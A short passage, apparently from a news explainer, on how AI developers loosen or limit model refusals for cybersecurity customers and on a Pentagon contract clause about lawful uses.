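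Security firms have a similar reason to want fewer refusals, because finding a flaw in a client's network can require the same knowledge as attacking it. Developers have responded with separate versions of their models or restricted access. Google has a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic offers the less restricted Mythos 5 only to partners it has approved. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, it presented the model as a tool for defensive cybersecurity and briefed government officials before releasing it to anyone outside the company.

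Developers have also relaxed checks for ordinary customers, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it dropped its pre-launch review.

With the CDC and Mythos, Anthropic decided which users to trust and what to let them do. The Pentagon wanted to make that decision itself for any lawful use. A developer that accepts such a clause can still check who the buyer is, but it can no longer use the contract to prohibit lawful uses it considers unsafe.
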